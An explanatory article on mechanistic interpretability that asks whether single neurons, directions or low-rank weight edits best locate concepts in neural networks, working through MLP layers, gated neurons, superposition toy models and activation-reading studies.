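# Are neurons the right unit for locating concepts in neural networks? Neurons, directions and low-rank model edits

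## Neurons, directions and rank-one weight changes

A neural network computes with numbers called weights, which are learned during training. Interpretability research tries to explain what trained weights do. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide this work into three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The later steps depend on the split. In a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, the parts could be single neurons, directions that run across many neurons, or pieces of the weight matrices. The same concept may appear spread across many parts under one split but confined to a few under another.

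For several years most of the field assumed that single neurons were a poor unit for locating concepts, but several groups disputed this in 2026. In the Goodfire study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concluded that the neurons of a current model are meaningful units of computation that researchers can study directly.

The disagreement is much older than language models. In neuroscience, the "neuron doctrine" of Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Charles Sherrington treated the single nerve cell as the structural and functional unit of the nervous system, and electrodes that record from one cell at a time let researchers study what each cell responds to. Geoffrey Hinton in 1981 and Paul Smolensky in 1986 argued that a concept in an artificial network need not have its own unit, and can instead be a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part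 in many patterns. This is called distributed representation, and it can require fewer units. Ten on-off units can stand for ten concepts if each concept gets its own unit, but they have 1,024 different patterns. However, an observer can no longer tell from one unit which concept is present. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers later found units with mixed responses in both animal brains and artificial networks. The best-known artificial case is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes how such polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, led the field to train second models that re-express a network's activity in cleaner units. The paper argues that the field had misread the evidence.

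### The MLP layer, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, a picture that interpretability researchers owe largely to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The layers of the model do not overwrite the residual stream. They add to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update for block number $i$ as

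$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and $m$ is the output of the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. After the last block, the model compares the final vector with one stored vector per vocabulary token, and the comparison gives each possible next token a score.

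The MLP layers hold the neurons. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model small enough to run on a home computer, lists 52 blocks, a residual stream of 6,656 numbers and 19,968 neurons per MLP layer. The model therefore has slightly more than a million neurons, and their weights account for about 20.7 billion of the 25.2 billion weights in its blocks.

In its older form, without a gate, an MLP layer does its work in three steps. (A rescaling of the input comes first in most models and does not matter here.)

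1. Each neuron has a fixed input vector $k_i$. The layer multiplies $k_i$ with the residual stream $x$ entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product $x \cdot k_i$, is large when $x$ points the same way as $k_i$.
2. A nonlinear function $f$ turns the sum into the neuron's activation. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.
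3. The activation scales a second fixed vector, the neuron's output vector $v_i$. The layer adds up the scaled output vectors of all its neurons, and the total goes into the residual stream.

In one line, leaving out constant terms:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compared this arrangement to a memory in which each $k_i$ is a key and each $v_i$ is its value. In later work on editing facts, "key" instead means the whole pattern of neuron activations that represents a subject, and "value" means the whole vector that the layer outputs for it.

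We can examine one neuron's contribution to the sum separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) compared neurons' output vectors directly with the stored vectors of the vocabulary tokens. For one neuron in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the highest-scoring tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The neuron's output vector is the same on every input, so this list never changes. Its activation changes from token to token and determines how much the neuron changes the scores. If a neuron raises a token's score by 0.7 and later layers don't alter the effect, the token becomes about twice as likely relative to tokens whose scores didn't change.

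Current models mostly add a gate. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gave each neuron two input vectors in place of one and multiplied the two results together. In the most common variant, SwiGLU, the activation is

$$\mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_i) \times (x \cdot u_i), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $g_i$ is the gate vector and $u_i$ the other input vector. Swish (also called SiLU) leaves large positive numbers almost as they are and pushes large negative ones close to zero. So a positive gate value lets the other factor through and a strongly negative one nearly blocks it. If the gate product is 2 and the other product is −1.5, the activation is about −2.6. Change the gate product to −3 and the activation shrinks to about +0.2.

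Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the extra matrix, and the model still predicted missing text better than the ReLU version, with a log-perplexity (a measure of error) of 1.636 against 1.677. He offers no explanation and attributes the result to "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

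The gate makes neurons harder to interpret. A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or add nothing. A gated neuron can also have a large negative activation, which adds the opposite of its output vector. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examines a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector matches the word "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate product was positive and the other product negative, so the neuron made the model less likely to predict "again". The strongest of these cases came just before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead". In 17.3% of cases both products were negative, which gives a positive activation. The strongest of these came where "again" was a fitting next word, such as after "once". Someone who looked only at the neuron's largest positive and negative activations would have missed these cases, which explain its output vector.

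### Directions, subspaces and bases

A layer with only two neurons is enough to show what a direction is. Write the activations as a pair, with neuron 1 first. Suppose that French text produces the pattern (1, 0) and legal text the pattern (1, 1), and that the patterns add. The concept "French" then lies on the axis of neuron 1, while the concept "legal" lies between the two axes. A text that is French to degree $f$ and legal to degree $l$ produces

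$$f \cdot (1, 0) + l \cdot (1, 1) = (f + l,\; l)$$

The activations are (1, 0) for a French poem, (1, 1) for an English contract and (2, 1) for a French contract. Neuron 1 fires on all three, so a researcher who collected the passages that activate it would call it polysemantic. But the two activations together still preserve all the information, since $f$ is the first minus the second and $l$ is the second.

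The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, each treated as one unit. All the combinations of one or more directions make up a subspace. A single direction gives a line through the origin, and the two directions here give the whole plane. A basis is a set of directions in which every activation pattern can be written in exactly one way. The neurons are one basis for the plane, "French" and "legal" are another, and so are any two directions that do not lie on the same line. No basis is special in the arithmetic alone, but the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so researchers call the neurons a privileged basis. A plane can contain at most two independent directions, so a third concept would have to overlap with the others, an arrangement called superposition.

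Directions between the axes also appear in real models. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes features in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 that combine a limited number of neurons that fire together. Related concepts reuse some of the same combinations. A concept may also need more than one direction. Sharkey and colleagues note that an early version of the idea that concepts are directions assumed each concept was one-dimensional, and that later work refuted that assumption.

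In the two-neuron layer, neuron 2 fires exactly when the text is legal, but calling it the "legal neuron" is misleading about what the layer loses without it. If someone switches neuron 2 off while the model is processing an English contract, the pattern (1, 1) becomes (1, 0), which is the pattern for French. Later layers would then receive a false signal that the text is French, when the aim was only to remove the information that it is legal.

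### Rank

Weights form matrices, and a matrix can be simple or complicated in a sense that its size does not reveal. The simplest kind is one column multiplied by one row:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry on the right is a number from the column times a number from the row. Such a matrix has rank one. The two-by-two matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank two, because it needs two such column-times-row products, added together. In general, a matrix's rank is the smallest number of these products that add up to it.

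A rank-one matrix measures its input along one direction, given by the row, and multiplies the column by the result. Suppose we add the matrix above to the two-neuron layer's second weight matrix, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. For activations $(f + l,\; l)$, the row (1, −1) gives $f + l - l = f$, so the change adds the vector (2, 1) to the output for every unit of "French" and nothing for "legal". The layer's output for an English contract is therefore unchanged, although every entry of the weight matrix may now be different.

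Replacing the row with (1, 0) changes only neuron 1's output vector. This change also has rank one, but it scales with $f + l$, so it disturbs English contracts as well as French poems. Rewriting one neuron's output vector is thus a special case of a rank-one update, in which the row is zero everywhere except at that neuron. In general, the row can pick out any direction across the neurons. Methods for editing facts choose a row that responds strongly to one subject and weakly to others.

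The second matrix of an MLP layer in Muse Glimmer has about 133 million entries. Specifying a rank-one update to it takes 26,624 numbers, with 6,656 for the column and 19,968 for the row. A low-rank update is the sum of a few rank-one updates. It is small in the sense that it has few independent directions, regardless of how many weights it changes.

### What it means to locate a concept

Saying that a concept is located somewhere in a network can mean that an observer can read the concept from that location, that the model uses that location to produce its output, or that intervening there can change the model's behaviour. Each claim requires a different test, and a location can pass one test and fail another.

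The usual way to test whether a concept can be read from activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from them. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. A probe for French could succeed by picking up a neuron that fires on accented letters, and it could succeed even if no later layer used the information. Reading activations without a probe has the same problem, because a record of what makes a neuron fire doesn't show what the neuron then does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. *Understanding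 Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) addresses this problem using only the weights, by measuring how closely each neuron's output vector resembles its two input vectors.

Researchers test whether a model uses a unit by ablating it, which means switching it off and seeing whether the output changes. They can set the unit to zero or to its average over many texts. Arora and colleagues point out that using zero may leave the network in a state that it never reaches in normal operation. Ablating a single neuron can also miss its contribution, because other neurons may compensate for the loss. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

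Interventions that change a model's behaviour are easy to over-interpret. Geva and colleagues raised the activations of ten neurons in GPT-2 and cut the toxicity of its text by almost half. This is good evidence that these neurons can make the output less toxic, but it doesn't show whether the unmodified model relies on them to control toxicity. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition at one point can outweigh the contributions of other layers, including those that contributed more to the original behaviour.

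Changing a model's behaviour can also leave the old knowledge in place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods of "unlearning", which retrain a model so that it can no longer answer questions on a hazardous subject such as cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

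## Theory and small trained models: when concepts line up with neurons

In the two-neuron layer described above, "French" lay along one neuron and "legal" lay between the two. Whether training aligns a concept with a single neuron or spreads it across several depends partly on the architecture, which leaves the axes of some spaces arbitrary, and partly on how many concepts a layer holds and how often each occurs. Researchers can work out much of the architecture's effect mathematically. To study the other factors, they have trained networks small enough to inspect every weight.

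### Rotating a space

Every layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream by multiplying the vector $x$ by some matrix $A$, and writes to it by adding the product of another matrix $B$ and the layer's own numbers. Choose any invertible matrix $M$, such as a rotation, and replace every $B$ with $MB$ and every $A$ with $AM^{-1}$. The stream now holds $Mx$ where it used to hold $x$, but each layer still reads

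$$A M^{-1} M x = A x$$

and the network gives the same output on every input. (The rescaling step before each layer complicates this a little. In its simplest form it allows rotations but not every invertible matrix.) If one coordinate had stood for "French" before the change, "French" may now be spread over all of them. The two networks behave identically, so nothing in the architecture favours putting concepts on the axes.

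A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes most of this freedom. Suppose the input sums of two ReLU neurons are (−1, 1). ReLU turns them into (0, 1). If we first rotate them by 45 degrees, they become (−1.41, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). No matrix can turn (0, 0) back into (0, 1), so the rotated network has lost information that the original kept.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which transformations a layer can undergo without such a loss. A layer with no nonlinearity can be transformed by any invertible matrix, but a ReLU layer allows only reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that reordering and rescaling are also the only options for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Neither operation changes which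 inputs a neuron responds to. Gated neurons also allow reversing both the input vector $u_i$ and the output vector $v_i$, which flips the sign of the activation but leaves the layer's output unchanged. The sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation therefore has meaning only in relation to the neuron's output vector.

The theorem only makes it possible for neurons to be special, so Godfrey and colleagues also ran experiments on image classifiers. They counted how many units in a standard network, ResNet-50, matched a human concept before and after rotating the axes. Rotation reduced the number, but not in two networks that had no activation function at the corresponding point. They also found signs that concepts don't line up exactly with neurons. When they joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start, reordering and rescaling the neurons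 kept the loss of accuracy below about 10% at most layers. An unrestricted matrix did clearly better, so the neurons of the two networks were not simply the same set in a different order.

### Which axes count in a transformer

By this argument, the axes of the residual stream should be arbitrary, and so should those of an MLP layer's output, which goes straight into the stream. Only the activations inside the layer, between the nonlinearity and the second matrix, have a privileged basis. Some researchers have treated the output coordinates as neurons, and Arora and colleagues measured a gap between using those coordinates and using the activations inside the layer.

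In trained models, however, the residual axes differ from other directions. Tim Dettmers found that a few residual coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), working at the AI company Anthropic, looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Their model had 200 million weights and 1,280 residual coordinates, of which 20 to 60 took extreme values in a typical layer. If concepts pointed in random directions, every coordinate would be a sum of many small contributions and the values would follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the vectors at random.

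They then ruled out two other possible causes. LayerNorm, the usual rescaling step, treats the axes slightly differently from other directions, but extreme values persisted with a version that does not. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic could also favour the axes, but rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its error, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original. When every layer used the same rotation, the extreme values moved from the stream to the coordinates in which the layers did their calculations. By elimination, Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in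 transformer*, reports that a 12-million-weight model trained with plain gradient descent, without Adam's scaling, has no privileged residual basis.

An axis can therefore stand out for reasons unrelated to meaning. These experiments explain why some coordinates are unusually large, but they are not evidence that any of those coordinates stands for a concept.

### More concepts than dimensions

The nonlinearity favors lining concepts up with neurons, and superposition is the leading explanation of why they often don't line up. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network could use these extra directions to represent more than $n$ concepts if it could tolerate some confusion between them.

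Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training would find such a solution. They made artificial data in which each input $x$ is a list of concept values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

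Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $W_i$ that stands for concept $i$. To read the concept back, the model takes the dot product of $h$ with the same direction, adds a constant $b_i$ called the bias, and applies ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each concept is:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

With five concepts and two dimensions, the model stored more concepts as sparsity increased. When every concept was always present, it gave the two most important concepts directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the model never stored more concepts than it had dimensions, however rare they were.

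The pentagon represents five concepts as directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart. The dot product is cos 72° = 0.31 between neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 between non-neighbours. Suppose every bias is −0.31 and only one concept is present, with value 1. Its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, and its neighbours' outputs are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0. The other two come to −0.81 − 0.31 = −1.12, which ReLU turns into zero. The only error is that the present concept's output is 0.69 instead of 1.

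Two concepts at once can cause worse errors, depending on where they lie:

| Concepts present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (non-neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, concepts 1 and 3 are both present, but each reads 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which becomes zero. Concept 2 lies between them and picks up 0.31 from each, so after the bias it reads 0.31 although it is absent. Trained models correct the low reading of 0.69 for a single concept by lengthening the directions. At a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a single concept reads exactly 1, but the false reading for concept 2 grows to 0.45.

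Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often two non-neighbouring concepts occur together. If each concept is either present or absent, and is present 5% of the time, then exactly one concept is present in about 20% of inputs, and exactly two non-neighbours in about 1%. At 50%, each of these cases makes up about 16% of inputs, and half of all inputs contain three or more concepts. ReLU matters because it sets negative readings to zero. Without it, each reading of −0.81 would count as an error even when only one concept was present.

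Rarer concepts also allow denser packing. Elhage and colleagues adapted a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse data from few measurements, to limit how many concepts such a model can hold. For concepts that are present with probability $p$, the limit on concepts per dimension is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p \log(1/p)}$$

By this formula, the limit is almost seven times as high for concepts that occur once in 1,000 inputs as for concepts that occur once in 100. Many concepts that a language model learns, such as little-known people, occur much less often than once in 1,000 inputs.

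Superposition also makes weights harder to interpret. In the pentagon, the combined matrix $W^{T}W$ contains a weight of 0.31 between each pair of neighbours, even though the concepts are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such a connection an interference weight and consider it a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to explaining how a model works in general.

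### Toy models with neurons

The pentagon model has no neurons in its middle layer. The maps into and out of that layer are linear, so rotating the pentagon to any angle gives an equally good model. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the middle layer as well. They gave it five neurons and ten concepts of decreasing importance. When concepts were present at least half the time, each neuron represented one concept. When concepts were present 20 to 50% of the time, three neurons represented one concept each, and the other two together represented three more. At 4% or less, every concept corresponded to a pair of neurons, and no neuron represented a single concept.

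This version had a flaw, as the paper concedes. The task was only to copy the input, so the ReLU in the middle was a hindrance, and the model avoided using it whenever it could. The next task was to compute the absolute value of each input, which does require ReLU:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

A model without superposition needs two neurons per concept, so 40 neurons can handle 20 concepts. This model had 100 concepts to handle. When each concept was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron served one concept, and the model left out the less important ones. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. So when concepts were rare, the model calculated with them in superposition as well as storing them that way.

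At intermediate levels, clean and polysemantic neurons appeared in the same layer, and the clean ones tended to represent the most important concepts. Many other neurons had one main concept with a large weight and minor ones with small weights. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would see only the main concept and judge the neuron clean.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

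A neuron can respond to unrelated concepts even when its layer has as many neurons as concepts, as neuron 1 did in the French and legal example. If a layer has no more concepts than neurons, and the concepts are linearly independent directions, some change of basis separates them all. Under superposition there are more concepts than neurons, so no basis can separate them all, and researchers have to look for a larger set of overlapping directions.

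Why would concepts lie off the axes if there is room on them? One possibility is that the pressure to align them is weak. Misalignment mainly causes errors when two concepts occur together, which almost never happens if both are rare, so random noise in training may matter more. The calculation may also call for mixtures. A ReLU layer can multiply two numbers by way of the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

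with some neurons that read $x + y$ and others that read $x - y$. A researcher who tests the layer by varying $x$ and $y$ separately will find neurons that respond to both. One could reply that $x + y$ is the real concept here and that the researcher was looking for the wrong one. This can happen with any concept the observer doesn't know. A neuron that tracked entropy would respond when a gas warms up and also when two gases mix, and it would look polysemantic to someone who had never studied thermodynamics.

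Networks may also represent some information without directions. For example, a group of on-off neurons could label memorised items with binary codes, so that no neuron would mean anything by itself. Mathematicians have constructed networks that work roughly like this, but they often need weights too large or too small for ordinary number formats, so training is unlikely to find them.

Another cause of polysemantic neurons is the way language models are scored. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four kinds of text, A to D, are equally common, and each has a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly on A but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the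 model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though a single on-or-off neuron leaves no room for overlapping directions.

Cammarata's alternative explanation of polysemantic neurons is based on how researchers read activations. The explanations are compatible, and superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of what researchers observe, but counting polysemantic neurons does not measure superposition.

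### Training models to have readable neurons

If architecture and training decide whether concepts line up with neurons, developers could try to build models in which they do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function. Their replacement, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input sum by its share in a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one and gives the largest numbers most of the total:

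$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \times \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

A concept on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread over four neurons shrinks, for example from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

To test readability, members of the team looked at about 20 text passages on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They succeeded for about 35% of neurons in ordinary models and about 60% in SoLU models of up to 40 layers. In the largest pair, with 64 layers and about 50 billion weights, they succeeded for 33% of neurons in the ordinary model and 42% in the SoLU model.

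Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models that were 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU restored performance, but perhaps by undoing part of SoLU's effect. LayerNorm enlarges vectors that SoLU has shrunk, so a pattern spread over many neurons can still reach later layers at full strength, even though it looks negligible in the activations that researchers inspect. The readability test has a related weakness. It used only each neuron's strongest activations, where a neuron with one main concept and several minor ones appears to represent only the main one. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the test. The 60% is therefore the share of neurons that are easy to describe when they fire strongly, which may be well above the share that represent only one concept.

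Anthropic's researchers eventually gave up on this approach. Bricken and colleagues report that they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which made superposition impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic, as the one-neuron example predicts. But Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer had earlier found a way to train toy models so that every neuron stood for one concept, in some cases with no apparent loss of performance. The scoring rule may explain the difference. Toy models usually minimise squared error, which need not favour polysemantic neurons, while language models minimise the error of predicted probabilities, which often favours them.

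At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the weights instead of the activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few residual coordinates. The restriction also gives the residual stream meaningful axes, because rotating them would generally fill the mostly zero matrices with nonzero weights, which the training doesn't allow.

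The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of each model that could still do them, holding everything else at its average value. At equal prediction error, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary, dense ones. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections and begins with two neurons in the first MLP layer. One produces a signal that marks any quotation mark, and the other produces a signal that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

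Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about inputs that weren't used to find the circuit is stronger evidence than a plausible description of a neuron.

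Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In sparse models' circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

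### From toy models to large ones

Toy models show that ordinary training can produce superposition and that rare concepts encourage it, but we cannot use them to measure how much of it a large language model contains. In a toy model, the designers choose the concepts, so they know how many there are, how often each occurs and which directions to look for. Nobody has this information for a large language model. A model with a million neurons might have enough for most of the concepts it uses, or it might have too few by a factor of 100, and the toy results are consistent with either case. Larger models have more neurons, but they may also represent more concepts.

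Elhage and colleagues pointed to some agreement between their toy models and real networks. In the image model InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where concepts are more specific and presumably rarer. They expected superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to appear in large models too, but were much less sure about the geometry. That caution seems justified, because most of their experiments used concepts that occur independently, while real concepts tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), correlated concepts formed circles and clusters of related meanings instead of the regular shapes of the original toy models. The months of the year, for example, were arranged according to how often they occur together.

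Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated some of the experiments and found that the conditions under which superposition appears also depend strongly on the activation function. The original toy models used ReLU, while most current language models use gated neurons. Many current models are also mixtures of experts, which run only some blocks of neurons on each token and so can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition.

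## What neurons respond to: evidence from reading activations

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run the network on many inputs, collect the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. The results first led researchers to use single neurons to locate concepts, then to give up on that approach, and in 2026 led some to return to it.

### Early detectors and the first controls

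In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a large network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found one unit that responded to human faces and another that responded to cats. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. They could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy by checking only whether this unit's value exceeded a threshold. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.9%.

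Such cases show that some neurons are readable, but not that neurons are better than other directions. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had already compared neurons with random directions in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). If $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations on image $x$, the images that most activate neuron $i$ are those with the largest $\phi(x) \cdot e_i$, where $e_i$ has a 1 for neuron $i$ and a 0 for every other neuron. They replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$ and collected the images with the largest $\phi(x) \cdot v$. These images seemed to share a theme just as often as the images for single neurons, and they concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

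However, they judged the images by eye, and a trained network gives similar images similar activations. The few images with the highest activations along almost any direction may therefore resemble one another, whether or not the direction represents anything.

David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human eye with a count in *Network Dissection*. They assembled 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects, mostly with an outline of where each concept appears. A unit in a convolutional image network applies the same detector at every position, so its activation on an image is a map. For each unit, the researchers marked the positions where its activation was in its own top 0.5% across the whole dataset. They then compared the marked area $M$ with the outlined area $L$ of each concept, adding up over all images:

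$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

The measure is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the measure exceeded 0.04. This is a lenient standard. Two areas of 100 pixels each pass if they share eight pixels, because 8/192 is slightly more than 0.04.

The rotation test used the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on pictures of scenes. Rotating the layer's 256 axes at random loses no information, but it reduced the number of distinct concepts that had a detector by about 80%. Partial rotations reduced it by less. Godfrey and colleagues later found a similar drop in ResNet-50, as described above.

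This comparison is better evidence than the earlier one because a direction has to pick out a concept across a whole dataset, not just in a few top images. But it relies on a list of concepts chosen in advance, so it misses any unit that detects something not on the list. It also compares neurons only with random directions, so a well-chosen set of directions could still be easier to interpret than the neurons.

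### The cat-face and car-front neuron

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues mostly argued for studying neurons. Their best example was a family of curve detectors in the image model InceptionV1. As well as looking at the images that activated each detector most, they drew artificial curves at different angles, read the weights that produce each detector, and checked that later neurons use the detectors to build more complex shapes.

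The same article made polysemantic neurons famous. Neuron 55 in layer 4e responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers considered whether these shared a subtle visual feature but rejected the idea, because artificial images optimised to activate the neuron contained eyes, whiskers, fur and shiny car bodies.

Olah and colleagues also described a circuit in which this mixing seemed to arise. One layer had a clean car detector, which combined signals for windows, wheels and car bodies. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had stored "car" across neurons that mainly detected other things, and later layers could recover it from the combination.

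### Harder tests in language models

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) then cast doubt on the method itself. For each of several datasets, it identified the sentences that most activated individual units of BERT, an early Google language model. A unit's top sentences often shared a clear pattern within one dataset but a different pattern in another, and the same was true of random directions. A researcher with only one dataset would have given a unit a confident but wrong label.

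Bolukbasi's team attributed it partly to the narrowness of each dataset and partly to geometry, since similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space. They studied coordinates of the vectors that BERT's layers pass on, which have no nonlinearity of their own to align them with concepts. The result is therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons, though the warning about datasets applies to any unit.

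In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from concepts instead of neurons. They trained probes that could use only $k$ neurons of an MLP layer and tested how well each probe predicted a concept. If a probe with $k = 1$ does almost as well as one with many neurons, one neuron carries most of the information about that concept that a probe can use. They tested more than 100 concepts in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights.

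How neurons represented concepts depended on the layer. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to one broad property of a text, such as being in French. In early layers, many neurons fired on large numbers of unrelated words and phrases, and the model could recognise a compound such as "social security" only from several neurons together. On average, larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons. But a sparse probe finds the neuron that best matches a concept in the test data, and that neuron may also respond to things the test data do not contain.

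A team at OpenAI that included Cammarata tried to describe every neuron in a model. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues applied three steps to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with the activations, and wrote a short description.
2. GPT-4 read new passages and used only the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token.
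3. The researchers scored the description by the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

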